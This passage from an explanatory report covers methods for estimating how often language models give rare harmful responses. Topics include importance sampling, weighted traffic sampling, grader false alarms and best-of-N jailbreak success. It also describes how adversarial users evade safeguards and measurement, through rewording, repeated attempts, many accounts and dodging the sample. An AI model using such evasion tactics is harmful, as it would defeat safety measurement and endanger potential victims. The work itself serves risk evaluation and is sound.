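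The line also describes a particular collection of queries. Pernice and Aranguri, in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, argue that it may reflect how the prompts in a dataset vary more than it reflects the model's behaviour. One of Jones and colleagues' examples supports this. Queries written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a higher worst-query risk than queries written by the cheaper Claude 3.5 Haiku, and the risk grew faster as the number of queries increased. So a forecast based on one writer's queries may not apply to another's, and neither model necessarily writes like a person who wants to make a weapon.

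Jones and colleagues assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution and that attackers don't change their queries in response to refusals, though real attackers do. Repeating the forecasts on live traffic would help with gradual changes in what people ask, but it couldn't predict a new method of attack.

### Asking the same question 10,000 times

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured how much an evaluator misses by sampling one response per query. They gave 313 harmful requests to five small open-weight models, without using jailbreaks. For each request, they collected each model's most likely response and 10,000 randomly sampled ones, and had another model judge whether any was harmful.

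| Model | Requests with a harmful response, one try | After 10,000 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The models' ranking also changed. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B were level on the first test, but Llama was clearly worse after 10,000 tries. Angell and colleagues report that the two models switched order after about 1,000 responses per request.

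These percentages depend on the number of tries, much as the share of users affected depends on the length of the period. A figure of 74% doesn't mean that Llama-3.1-8B is likely to answer any particular harmful request. But if 10,000 people sent a popular chatbot the same request in the same words, their requests would in effect repeat this experiment.

The judge could also have inflated the figures. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless response in 10,000 would flag at least one response for 63% of requests, even if every response were harmless. Olmo-3-7B's figure of 17.9% limits how much of the effect can be false alarms. If the judge's false-alarm rate is the same for every model, it can't be above about 1 in 50,000, because Olmo's figure would otherwise be higher. False alarms could then account for at most about 18 of Llama-3.1-8B's 74 percentage points.

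Small changes in wording can change the estimated elicitation probability by several orders of magnitude. Angell and colleagues had a language model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective. For one request to Phi-4, the estimate rose from about one in a million to 19% with the worst of the 25 rewordings. An elicitation probability therefore applies to an exact wording, and a test of one phrasing is weak evidence of what will happen when a person phrases the request differently.

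Angell and colleagues also used part of this collection to predict the worst elicitation probabilities in the rest, and the predictions matched well. If F(τ) is the share of tested queries with an elicitation probability of at most τ, the predicted chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds τ is

1 − F(τ)ⁿ

However, they split the reworded requests at random, with 30% for testing and 70% for checking, so nearly every original request would have had rewordings in both parts. The result shows that the method can predict risk for new wordings of familiar requests, which is easier than predicting it for requests on a new subject.

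### Sampling from a less safe model

Sampling 10,000 responses to every query takes a lot of compute, and even that is far too few if the elicitation probability is one in a billion. Wu and Hilton began work on this problem, which they call *low probability estimation*, in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024). They studied very small language models that always choose the most likely next token (a word or part of a word), and estimated how often randomly drawn inputs would make the model output one particular token, with probabilities ranging from one in 100,000 to one in a billion.

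One of their methods is *importance sampling*, which means sampling from a different distribution where the rare event is more common and then correcting for the difference. Wu and Hilton applied it to the inputs, by searching for ones that produced the token. Angell and colleagues apply it to the responses. They keep the query fixed and sample from an altered, less safe version of the model. If x₁ to xₖ are the sampled responses, the estimate is

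elicitation probability ≈ (1/k) × Σ [P(xᵢ) / Q(xᵢ)] × h(xᵢ)

P(xᵢ) is the probability that the original model would write response xᵢ, and Q(xᵢ) is the probability that the altered model would. The term h(xᵢ) is 1 if the response is harmful and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the altered model gives a harmful response half the time, and the original model is on average 5,000 times less likely to write those responses. Each harmful response then counts for an average of 0.0002 instead of 1, so the estimate is 0.5 × 0.0002, or one in 10,000. Angell and colleagues found that the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling, and that 500 could be enough to estimate a probability of about one in 10,000. With 500 ordinary samples, an evaluator would see no harmful response 95% of the time.

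The estimate is right on average, but any single estimate can be badly wrong if the altered model rarely produces some kinds of harmful response that the original produces. Suppose the original model has two kinds of harmful response, each with a probability of one in 20,000. The altered model produces the first kind half the time and the second only once in a million responses. A sample of 1,000 responses will nearly always miss the second kind, so the evaluator will get about half the true figure, with no sign that anything is missing. About one such sample in 1,000 will include the second kind, and its estimate will be about 500 times too high.

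Outside auditors usually can't use the method on commercial models because it requires access to the model's internals. Angell and colleagues also left out multi-turn conversations and models that reason before answering, although they describe how to extend the formula to both.

Pernice and Aranguri instead mix the original model with a less safe version in varying proportions, measure how often the riskier mixtures comply with harmful requests, and extrapolate to the original. Their method needed up to 30 times fewer responses than ordinary sampling to distinguish requests the model would sometimes answer from those it never answered in 100,000 tries. It also outperformed importance sampling. But they tested only one small model, and no theory justifies their straight-line extrapolation.

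Evaluators can also look for rare failures across many queries. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) does this for maths problems whose numbers can vary. The errors came mostly from a small set of inputs, so the paper sampled those more heavily and corrected for the oversampling. It estimated error rates of 0.01% to 0.1% with a relative standard error of about 1%. This works because the researchers wrote down the full range of possible problems in advance, but nobody has such a list for requests to a chatbot.

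In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) make up for the lack of a list by generating prompts from a mathematical formula. They then estimate the probability of the rare event in stages. If 10% of prompts produce a fairly long response, 10% of those produce a longer one, and so on, the event at the fifth stage has a probability of one in 100,000, although no single stage is rare. This let them estimate how often models produce extremely long responses with as few as 200 evaluations. But they got very different probabilities for the same model when they used different formulas, and they describe the results as "controlled reference measures" that don't estimate how common the behaviour is in real use.

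The best method can also depend on which errors are worse. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) compared several methods on small models. Some methods that search for inputs that trigger the rare event often found none and estimated its probability as exactly zero. One of the two strongest methods tended to overestimate, and it scored best only when the scoring penalised underestimates heavily. A developer worried about catastrophic misuse might reasonably prefer that method, while one deciding which of many minor faults to investigate first might not.

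### When false alarms outnumber failures

All of these methods need a grader, unless the harmful output is a fixed sentence or token. When catastrophic responses are very rare, even an excellent grader produces mostly false alarms. Suppose one response in a million is catastrophic, and the grader catches every one but also wrongly flags one harmless response in 10,000. In 10 million responses, it will flag 10 real cases and about 1,000 harmless ones, so the measured rate will be about 101 times the true rate.

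The evaluator could try to subtract the false alarms, but would need to know their rate very precisely. Measuring a false-alarm rate of one in 10,000 to within 1% takes about 10,000 false alarms, and therefore 100 million responses known to be harmless. Even then, the remaining uncertainty would be one in a million, as large as the rate the evaluator wants to measure.

Checking the flagged responses by hand is more practical. If human reviewers wrongly confirm 1% of the 1,000 false alarms, 10 will remain alongside the 10 real cases. A second, independent review could remove nearly all of the remaining false alarms. But reviewers tend to find the same cases confusing, so their mistakes may not be independent.

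Reviewing flagged responses doesn't recover the failures that the grader missed. If the grader catches only half of all failures, zero flags in 100,000 responses gives an upper bound on the failure rate of 0.006% instead of 0.003%. In general, the bound is 3/(n × r), where n is the number of responses and r is the share of failures that the grader catches. Estimating r is hard when nobody has seen a real catastrophic response. The evaluator has to invent examples, and the grader may catch those more often than real ones.

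False alarms can also make a forecast too low. In the earlier example, the one-in-100 and one-in-1,000 queries had elicitation probabilities of 0.000001 and 0.0001. A grader that wrongly flagged one response in 10,000 would raise the measured values to about 0.0001 and 0.0002. These values are much closer together, so the fitted line would rise more slowly with the number of queries. The forecast for the one-in-100,000 query would fall by a factor of about 25, from 1.7% to about 0.07%.

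### Requests that may occur only once

Some catastrophic requests may be so rare that even a complete record of traffic would reveal little about them. Suppose a developer used a perfect grader on every ChatGPT message for a year, over 900 billion of them, and found no catastrophic response. By the rule of three, the expected number could still be as high as three a year. If the developer had found one, the 95% range for the expected number would be about 0.03 to 5.6 a year. A company therefore can't use its own traffic to show that the chance of a catastrophe is below one in 1,000 a year.

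The target distribution is also hard to define for such a request. Last year's traffic is only one sample of what people might have asked, and next year's may include something nobody has asked before. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, gives the example of a model that behaves well until it detects that the year is 2032. No sample of real conversations from 2026 would contain a failure, and the ten worst queries would be no help in predicting one. He thinks studying a model's internals is more promising for such cases than observing its responses.

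For deliberate misuse, an evaluator can split the problem into two parts:

expected successes per year = serious attempts per year × chance that an attempt succeeds

Suppose five people a year seriously try to get help with a weapon, and each sends 200 queries that each have a 0.1% chance of eliciting a harmful response. If the responses are independent, each person has an 18% chance of getting at least one harmful response, which gives about 0.9 successes a year. People who learn from refusals would probably succeed more often. Those five people would send 1,000 of the year's 900 billion messages, so a random sample of a million messages would have only about a 0.1% chance of including any of theirs.

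The number of attempts has to come from elsewhere, such as police investigations, and may be little better than a guess. The chance that an attempt succeeds is easier to study, because the evaluator doesn't have to wait for someone to try. They can define a hypothetical attacker, as the Health and Safety Executive defines a hypothetical person living beside a plant. The attacker might have a chemistry degree and spend a week trying to get instructions for a particular weapon. The unit is then a whole attempt, so the evaluator doesn't have to decide whether two wordings are the same request. If the evaluator publishes this chance separately, readers can combine it with their own estimate of how many people will try.

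A failed attempt by a team of testers is useful evidence only if the same team would probably have succeeded against a dangerous model. In Kaur's example, a team would succeed 90% of the time against a dangerous model and 10% of the time against an acceptable one. A single failed attempt then divides the odds that the model is dangerous by nine. An ordinary test set would need about 4,400 prompts without the model failing to provide equally strong evidence that its failure rate is one in 2,000 rather than one in 1,000. But if the team would succeed against the acceptable model 85% of the time, a failed attempt lowers the odds by only a third.

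A developer can measure the first of those success rates by having the team attack a model known to have the dangerous ability. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build such models, but almost none publish how often their testers succeed against them.

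## How adversarial users affect weighted sampling

An evaluator who can grade only a little of the real traffic can sample the most suspicious messages more heavily and correct for this afterwards. This works well for ordinary rule-breaking but much less well for *adversarial users*, who choose their queries to obtain harmful output and adapt when the system refuses.

### Pinterest's daily sample

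The image-sharing site Pinterest has used weighted sampling every day for over a year. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe how the system works. Like Meta, Pinterest wants to know what share of all views went to posts that break a given rule. If post j got Cⱼ views in a day, and Yⱼ is 1 if the post breaks the rule and 0 if it doesn't, then

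prevalence = Σ CⱼYⱼ / Σ Cⱼ

The site can have tens of millions of posts to consider each day, so it draws a sample of 10,000 to 100,000 per rule. The chance of drawing a particular post is proportional to

wⱼ = Cⱼ^ν × (sⱼ^γ + ε)

Here sⱼ is a risk score from Pinterest's existing safety models, and the exponents ν and γ control how much views and the score affect a post's chance of being sampled. If both exponents are 0, every post has about the same chance. If ν is 1 and γ is 0, the chance depends only on views, and if both are 1, it depends on views times score. The small constant ε keeps the chance above zero however low the score is.

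A language model then labels each drawn post. To undo the uneven sampling, the *Hansen–Hurwitz ratio estimator* divides each result by pⱼ, the probability of drawing that post:

estimated prevalence = Σ (CⱼYⱼ / pⱼ) / Σ (Cⱼ / pⱼ)

Both sums run over the draws. The risk score affects which posts get a label, but not what the label is.

In this invented example, 110 posts appear on the site in one day.

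| | Harmless posts | Rule-breaking posts |
|---|---|---|
| Number of posts | 100 | 10 |
| Views per post | 9,000 | 1,000 |
| Risk score | 0.01 | 0.9 |
| Views × score | 90 | 900 |
| Chance of drawing each post | 0.5% | 5% |
| Views / chance | 1,800,000 | 20,000 |

The rule-breaking posts got 10,000 of the 910,000 views, or 1.1%. In 100 weighted draws, about 50 will be rule-breaking posts. The estimator corrects for the weighting, so an even split gives an estimate of 1.1%, with a relative standard error of about 20%. An evaluator who drew posts in proportion to views alone would find about one rule-breaking post in 100 draws, and would need about 2,300 draws to be as precise.

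In production, the share of violations in the weighted samples for three kinds of rule was 6.0, 11.4 and 10.8 times the share in samples drawn by views alone. The number of labels needed may fall by less than these factors, because violations with low scores still get large weights and can add most of the noise. Pinterest keeps the prevalence figures confidential, so outsiders can't calculate the reduction.

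Dobi and colleagues also track an *effective sample size*, which falls as the weights become more uneven. If a = C / p for each draw, it is

(Σ a)² / Σ a²

The 100 draws in the example have an effective sample size of only about 51, even though they estimate prevalence as precisely as 2,300 draws by views would. The effective sample size is a useful warning about uneven weights, but it can badly understate the precision of a harm rate when the risk score is good. Dobi and colleagues use it in a rule of thumb for the margin of error, which they limit to cases where the weights don't vary too much. In this example, the rule would imply a relative standard error of about 130%.

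Labelling errors need a separate correction. If the labeller catches a share r of violations and wrongly flags a share f of harmless posts, the *Rogan–Gladen* formula gives

true prevalence = (measured prevalence − f) / (r − f)

With a measured prevalence of 2%, an r of 90% and an f of 1%, the corrected figure is about 1.1%. If the measured prevalence were 0.9%, the corrected figure would be negative. The rates r and f also have to describe all views, so an evaluator who checks the labeller only on the drawn posts, which are unusually suspicious, has to weight those checks too. Pinterest treats the correction as optional and leaves it out of its main figure, but monitors r and f over time.

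### Changing the target from queries to users

The same method works for a chatbot. If yᵢ is 1 when response i is harmful, pᵢ is the probability of drawing it and vᵢ is how much it should count in the target distribution, the estimate is

Σ (vᵢyᵢ / pᵢ) / Σ (vᵢ / pᵢ)

Setting every v to 1 gives the per-query rate, and setting each v to 1 divided by the number of messages the sender sent gives the mean per-user rate. The evaluator can therefore calculate both rates from one set of graded responses.

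Reweighting a uniform sample of messages to estimate the mean per-user rate makes the estimate less precise. In a uniform sample of 100,000 messages from the invented week, about 91,500 come from heavy work users, whose messages get very little weight in that rate. The effective sample size is therefore only about 10,300. An evaluator who plans to report both the per-message and per-user rates should sample more messages from light users from the start.

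Reweighting can't give the share of users affected, because measuring that share requires grading nearly everything each person wrote. Dobi and colleagues have the same difficulty with what they call user reach, the share of daily users who saw at least one violating post. They suggest sampling users first and then sampling each user's views, but leave the details to future work.

To represent potential victims, a grader could record how many people each response harmed, but the estimated total would double-count anyone harmed by two responses.

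### What the guarantee requires

Weighted estimators are attractive because they are *unbiased*, or nearly so for ratio estimators. This means that the average of the estimates over many repeated samples would equal the true value. This holds even if the risk score is poor, as long as every case in the target population has a known inclusion probability above zero. To use the result as a forecast, the evaluator must also assume that the population won't react to the measurement or to the next model.

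A poor score does make the estimate noisier. In *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026) tested a method that divides cases into groups (*strata*), samples each group in proportion to its size, and uses a risk score to choose cases within it. They compared its mean squared error with that of random sampling, and a relative efficiency above 1 means the method had the smaller error. On a breast cancer dataset with 50 labels, weighting by the score alone had a relative efficiency of 0.92, but adding strata raised it to 1.65. On images of handwritten digits with 100 labels, the combined method reached 8.97.

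They warn that the gains can disappear when the score is badly wrong. Their classifiers made errors in 0.44% to 19% of cases, so the experiments don't show how well the method would work for events that occur once in ten million cases.

*Inverse Probability Weighting* (Datta and Polson, 2026) retells the statistician D. Basu's famous example of an unbiased estimator whose estimates nobody should believe. A circus owner wants to know the total weight of his 50 elephants but will weigh only one. He plans to weigh Sambo, a typical elephant, and multiply by 50. The circus statistician objects and has him draw an elephant at random, with a probability of 99/100 for Sambo and 1/4,900 for each of the others. If they draw Sambo, the estimate is Sambo's weight times 100/99. If they draw Jumbo, the largest, it is Jumbo's weight times 4,900. Both estimates are absurd, even though the estimator is right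 on average.

Ratio estimators solve the elephant problem because they also divide by the estimated number of elephants. The result is then 50 times the weight of the sampled elephant, which works because elephants weigh roughly the same. Ratio estimators would not help with catastrophic messages, since nearly every message has a value of 0 and a handful have a value of 1.

### A billion messages and 100 catastrophes

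A company has a billion messages, of which 100 led to a catastrophic response. Its risk score flags 100,000 messages, including 10 of those 100. Reviewers check all the flagged messages and 200,000 drawn at random from the rest, and they make no mistakes.

Each message in the random part represents about 5,000 messages. The score missed 90 catastrophic messages, and the expected number of these that reviewers will find is 90 / 5,000 = 0.018, so they will nearly always find none.

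| Missed cases found at random | Share of runs | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.2% | 10 |
| 1 | 1.8% | About 5,010 |
| 2 or more | 0.02% | About 10,010 or more |

The average estimate is 10 + 0.018 × 5,000 = 100, which is correct. But about 98% of runs give an estimate that is too low by a factor of ten, and the rest give one that is too high by a factor of 50 or more.

The usual margin of error doesn't reveal the problem either. When the random part contains no catastrophic messages, its estimated variance is zero, and the flagged part has no sampling error because the reviewers checked all of it. The standard formula therefore gives a 95% range from 10 to 10.

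To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 90, the reviewers would have to check about 33 million random messages. They could also repeat the smaller review every day for a year, on a new billion messages each time, and average the results. They would then expect to find between six and seven such messages, and the standard error would fall to about 35. That would be useful, but only if the number of catastrophic messages and how well the score caught them stayed about the same all year.

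Neither is likely with adversarial users. They have a reason to make harmful requests look harmless, so the most dangerous messages may get the lowest risk scores and therefore the largest weights. Datta and Polson note that weighted estimates of this kind are especially volatile when items with large values have small inclusion probabilities. Even at Pinterest, a few highly weighted posts can disproportionately affect the daily figure when violations are very rare.

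### How adversarial users change the population

Weighting cannot account for users outside the sampling frame, and adversarial users may avoid the frame on purpose. If everyone who planned to misuse a chatbot learned which conversations the company sampled and misused it only in the others, the measured rate of misuse would fall to zero while the true rate stayed the same.

One person can also have many accounts. Suppose someone joins the invented week and obtains 100 harmful responses from 100 requests. Using one account, they raise the mean per-user rate from 0.10% to 0.11%. With 100 accounts that each send one request, they raise it to 1.09%. The per-query rate is about 0.045% either way. Splitting the requests also makes one person's misuse look like isolated incidents involving 100 people, even to an evaluator who links messages by account.

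A user who sends many messages can make the per-query harm rate misleading by inflating its denominator. An attacker who sends 5,000 messages and gets one harmful response has a harm rate of 0.02%, lower than the average for the invented week. Adding this attacker would slightly reduce the per-query rate, from 0.03595% to 0.03588%, even though the number of harmful responses would rise. Someone who sent a million harmless automated messages would cut the rate almost in half.

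An evaluator who samples only accounts that are still active at the end of the month will miss the harmful responses that went to banned accounts. Keeping the old messages in the frame easily avoids this. Bans also select for users whom the company can't detect, which is harder to deal with. If the company in the earlier example blocked every message that its score flagged, the 10 catastrophic messages that it can recognise would disappear and the other 90 would remain. Its weighted estimate would then be zero in about 98% of runs, which would suggest that the company had prevented all of the catastrophes when it had prevented only 10% of them.

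This is a risk whenever a company uses the same models to block content and to choose its sample. Pinterest takes its risk scores from its enforcement models but labels posts with a separate model. The separate labeller prevents shared mistakes about posts in the sample, but it can't help with posts outside it.

### When the traffic depends on the model

Attackers may change their queries when the model changes. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) uses D(θ) for the distribution of cases that results from deploying model θ. The model's *performative risk*, PR(θ), is its average loss over D(θ). If the loss is 1 for a harmful response and 0 for any other, PR(θ) is the per-query rate of harmful responses in the traffic that results from deploying the model.

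They also define a *decoupled* risk, DPR(θ, θ′), which is the average loss of model θ′ over the traffic that model θ attracts. This is what an evaluator estimates by replaying old conversations with a new model. The difference between two models' real harm rates therefore has two parts:

PR(new) − PR(old) = [DPR(old, new) − PR(old)] + [PR(new) − DPR(old, new)]

The first bracket is the effect of giving the old queries to the new model. The second is the effect of users changing what they ask, which evaluators can't measure from old traffic, however much they have.

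For example, attackers might make 1,000 attempts a month, 900 of one kind and 100 of another. The old model fails on 10% of the first kind and 5% of the second, which gives 95 harmful responses. The new model never fails on the first kind but still fails on 5% of the second. Replaying the old attempts predicts five harmful responses, a drop of 95%. If all the attackers switch to the second kind, however, there will be 50, which is ten times the forecast but still 47% fewer than with the old model.

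Williams and colleagues found that queries to an older model were a tolerable substitute for queries to a newer one, but those queries came mostly from people with no reason to react to the model's refusals. There is good reason to expect attackers to react, since they routinely find new attacks that work on new models, according to *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025).

*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, treats adversarial attacks as one case of performative prediction. But the theory's main guarantees may not apply to them. Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining will settle on a stable model under several conditions. One is that a small change in the model shifts the traffic only a little:

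distance between D(θ) and D(θ′) ≤ ε × distance between θ and θ′

Attackers could easily violate this condition. Fixing a single weakness may barely change the model's parameters, yet cause everyone who relied on that weakness to switch to another.

*Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) notes that nearly all earlier work assumed a weak and smooth reaction of this kind. It proves a result for any reaction, even an abrupt one, by letting the developer choose at random from a mixture of models. The proof still requires a convex loss (bowl-shaped, with no separate low points), and the training loss of a large language model isn't convex.

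Even a stable model, one that retraining on its own traffic would leave unchanged, could do a lot of harm. Perdomo and colleagues also assume that deploying the same model at two different times produces the same traffic. But attackers learn from their own failures and from one another, so an unchanged model may become less safe.

### One attempt or 5,000

A per-query rate gives the chance that one attempt succeeds, but an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 5,000 attempts is 1 − 0.999^5000, or 99.3%. The 99.3% figure is the relevant one for a potential victim of a persistent attacker, although 0.1% is still relevant to someone who sends a single query.

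The higher figure depends heavily on its assumptions. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, warn that such a calculation may not describe attackers who adapt or requests that differ in difficulty. They add that picking the most harmful of many responses can increase the effect of a grader's false alarms.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, allow the chance of success to differ between requests. They model it with a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. The share of requests on which an attacker has succeeded after N attempts is then approximately

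1 − [Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)] × N^(−α)

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that aren't whole. A small α means that many requests almost never succeed, so extra attempts help less.

In each row below, the average chance of success on one attempt is 0.1%.

| How the chance varies between requests | Success within 5,000 attempts |
|---|---|
| 0.1% for every request | 99.3% |
| Beta distribution with α = 0.1 and β = 99.9 | About 33% |
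| 10% for one request in 100, zero for the rest | 1% |

A per-query rate of 0.1% can therefore mean either almost certain success or almost certain failure. An evaluator has to repeat the same requests to tell which. Feng and colleagues used 100 attempts per request to predict success over 1,000, with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method. They also found that, on one OpenAI model, one attack method had a lower success rate than another on a single attempt but a higher one by the 15th. Their estimates apply only to the requests, model and grader they tested, and only if the attacker doesn't learn between attempts.

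An attacker who learns will do better than the formula predicts, and one who faces bans or usage limits will do worse. If a company could permanently ban this attacker after 50 attempts, the chance of success in the first row would fall from 99.3% to 4.9%. The per-query rate would still be 0.1%, so it would not reflect this very effective safeguard.

*Helpful to a Fault* (2026) proposes measuring how long an attacker takes to first succeed within a fixed budget, on the grounds that an ordinary success rate ignores how much effort the attack takes. The paper uses survival analysis, the statistics medical researchers use for the time until death or relapse, which can account for attackers who run out of time without succeeding. If half of them succeed within a day and the others stop after a week, the evaluator can record only that the others would have needed more than a week, instead of assuming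 they could never succeed.

Some attacks on current systems take far fewer than thousands of attempts. *International AI Safety Report 2025* looked at developers' own figures for prompt injection, the use of inputs designed to get past a model's safeguards. Attackers given ten tries succeeded about half the time. If those tries were independent and equally likely to work, a single-try test would show a success rate of only about 7%.

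### Alternatives to a single rate

An evaluator can put suspected adversarial users in a separate stratum and sample it heavily. Meta does something similar when it samples more views from places where it expects more violations. In the example with a billion messages, suppose 80 of the 90 missed catastrophes came from a group of accounts that together sent 10 million messages. If the reviewers drew their 200,000 messages from that group, the chance of finding none would fall from 98% to 20%, and each catastrophe they found would add 50 to the estimate instead of 5,000. They would still need a second sample from the remaining traffic to cover the other ten. The method also works only while the evaluator can tell which accounts belong in the stratum, and attackers have a reason to make their accounts look ordinary.

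Publishing a bound would be more honest than publishing an estimate of 10. Meta gives only an upper limit for violations that are too rare to estimate. With no catastrophic messages among 200,000 random ones, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 15,000 in the unflagged traffic, so the company could report a total of between 10 and about 15,000. This range contains the true value, but it is too wide for most decisions. It also applies only to past traffic inside the frame, so the total may exceed it next month if attackers change their queries.

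Worst-case testing doesn't require sampling attackers. Skilled testers try to break the safeguards, and the evaluator reports whether they succeed. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) looked for *universal jailbreaks*, methods that get a model to answer almost any forbidden question. In tests on dangerous weapons and cyberattacks in July 2026, they found 63 for Grok 4.5 and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the two worst results. This is strong evidence that both models had serious weaknesses, but Grok was not necessarily three and a half times as dangerous, because an attacker needs only one working method. And since the testers used a sample of known kinds of attack, a model with no failures could still be vulnerable to other kinds.

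Worst-case tests are also hard to pass. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that progress on worst-case robustness is slow and that attackers still succeed at a high rate. If nearly every model fails, a test is more useful when it measures how much effort an attack takes. Like OpenAI's hard prompts, these tests are a poor guide to how often harm occurs in ordinary traffic.

### Modelling the attacker's effort

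*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) sets out a way to estimate harm from tests of effort. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. This one concerns novices with less than $30,000 who spend more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm.

The developer first pays a team of testers to get answers to a set of harmful requests, and records how long each tester spends evading the safeguards. Constant bans would make this slow and erratic, so during the main test the developer tells testers when it would have banned them instead of actually banning them. A second team measures how long it takes to get a new account after a ban, and the developer adds that time to the first team's results.

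Experts then estimate how many people try each year (a), how much damage a success does (D), and how long people are willing to spend. If f(t) is the distribution of that time and p(t) is the chance of success for someone who spends time t,

expected harm per year = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

The safeguards enter through p(t). Someone who needs answers to r requests, and could make Q requests a day without safeguards, would finish in r/Q days. If evading the safeguards takes another E(r) days, then

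p with safeguards (r/Q + E(r)) = p without safeguards (r/Q)

In other words, attackers can reach the same chance of success, but it takes them longer, and some will give up first. The developer subtracts the harm that would occur if the assistant didn't exist. (The paper's formula for that baseline contains the success curve for the unprotected assistant, evidently by mistake.)

Suppose 100 people make an attempt each year. Without an AI assistant, each person's chance of success rises by 0.01 percentage points for each day they spend on it. With an assistant that has no safeguards, it rises by 0.05 points a day. If the assistant has safeguards, evading them takes 50 days.

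| Time people will spend | People | Success with no assistant | Success with unprotected assistant | Success with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 days | 80 | 0.2% | 1% | 0.2% |
| 60 days | 15 | 0.6% | 3% | 0.6% |
| 200 days | 5 | 2% | 10% | 7.5% |
| Expected successes per year | | 0.35 | 1.75 | 0.63 |

The safeguards remove about 80% of the successes that the assistant would have added. The five most patient people account for all of the remaining increase, so the result depends almost entirely on how many such people there are.

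The table differs from the formula only for people with 20 days. The formula gives them no chance of success once safeguards are in place, which is lower than their chance with no assistant. I assumed instead that they would give up on the assistant and use other means, as a sensible attacker would.

Clymer and colleagues also address the problem that traffic depends on the model. The developer keeps its testers working after release, updates the estimate as they find new weaknesses, and fixes the system or restricts access within a month if the risk is on course to exceed a set limit. In one simulation with made-up inputs, the risk took three months to cross the limit after a universal jailbreak appeared, so responding within a month was fast enough. This wouldn't work for harms that take only a few requests, because the man who made 30 degrading images in the invented week would have finished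 long before anyone updated the estimate.

They call their model a toy with highly uncertain inputs. A developer can make every assumption cautious, but they warn that overly cautious evaluations risk "crying wolf" and needlessly burdening companies.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models nine kinds of cyberattack using the number of attackers, attempts per attacker, the chance of success and the damage. Nine security experts estimated how AI would change these quantities for one kind of attack. They disagreed much more about numbers of attackers, numbers of attempts and damage than about probabilities, partly because a probability can't exceed 1. The most uncertain quantities are therefore the ones that testing a model helps least to estimate. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures to make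 decisions.

It can also be a mistake to estimate the inputs separately. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, argue that methods developed for engineered systems are generally unjustified for terrorism because terrorists, unlike mechanical parts, research their options before choosing one. If a new model doubles the chance that an attack succeeds, and the better odds triple the number of attempts, the number of successes will rise sixfold. An evaluator who held the number of attempts fixed would predict only a doubling.

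### Comparing worst cases with ordinary benefits

Critics of worst-case testing can object that its results can't be weighed against a system's everyday benefits. If testers break the safeguards in 40 hours, that doesn't show how many people will be harmed. A ban on releasing any model that skilled testers can break might also exclude nearly every useful one.

One reply is to convert the worst case into expected harm, which has the same units as the benefits. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, argue that this would let people compare AI with other risks and set limits like those in aviation. US aviation regulators require that failures that would prevent a safe landing occur less than once in a billion flight hours.

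Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, apply the idea to cyberattacks. They multiply the number of attacks by the chance of success and the damage, subtract the harm that would occur without AI, and adjust for who can use the model. On their central assumptions, releasing a highly capable model would add less than $1 billion of harm a year only if effective access were about 1.5% of its level under public release.

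That implies about $67 billion of added harm a year from a public release, but Anterola and colleagues chose the input values themselves as illustrations. They put the annual cost of cybercrime without AI at $500 billion, with a 90% range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. That uncertainty alone could put the permitted access anywhere between about 0.75% and 7.5%, instead of at 1.5%. So the reply shows that a comparison is possible in principle, but the answer may still depend mostly on guesses about attackers. A measure of expected harm also counts one attack that kills 1,000 people the same as 1,000 separate deaths, which people who care about societal risk would dispute.

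An evaluator can make the guesswork easier to see by reporting the break-even number of attempted attacks, at which a feature's expected harm equals its benefit. Suppose a new feature would save 50 lives a year in ordinary use, and a successful attack would kill 1,000 people. If the feature raises an attacker's chance of success by 10 percentage points, it adds an average of 100 deaths per attempt, so it does more good than harm only if there is less than one serious attempt every two years. If it raises the chance by 0.01 points, the break-even number is 500 attempts a year. An expert who expects 5 attempts a year and one who expects 50 would both reject the feature in the first case and accept it in the second. They would disagree if the increase were 0.5 points, because the break-even number would be 10.
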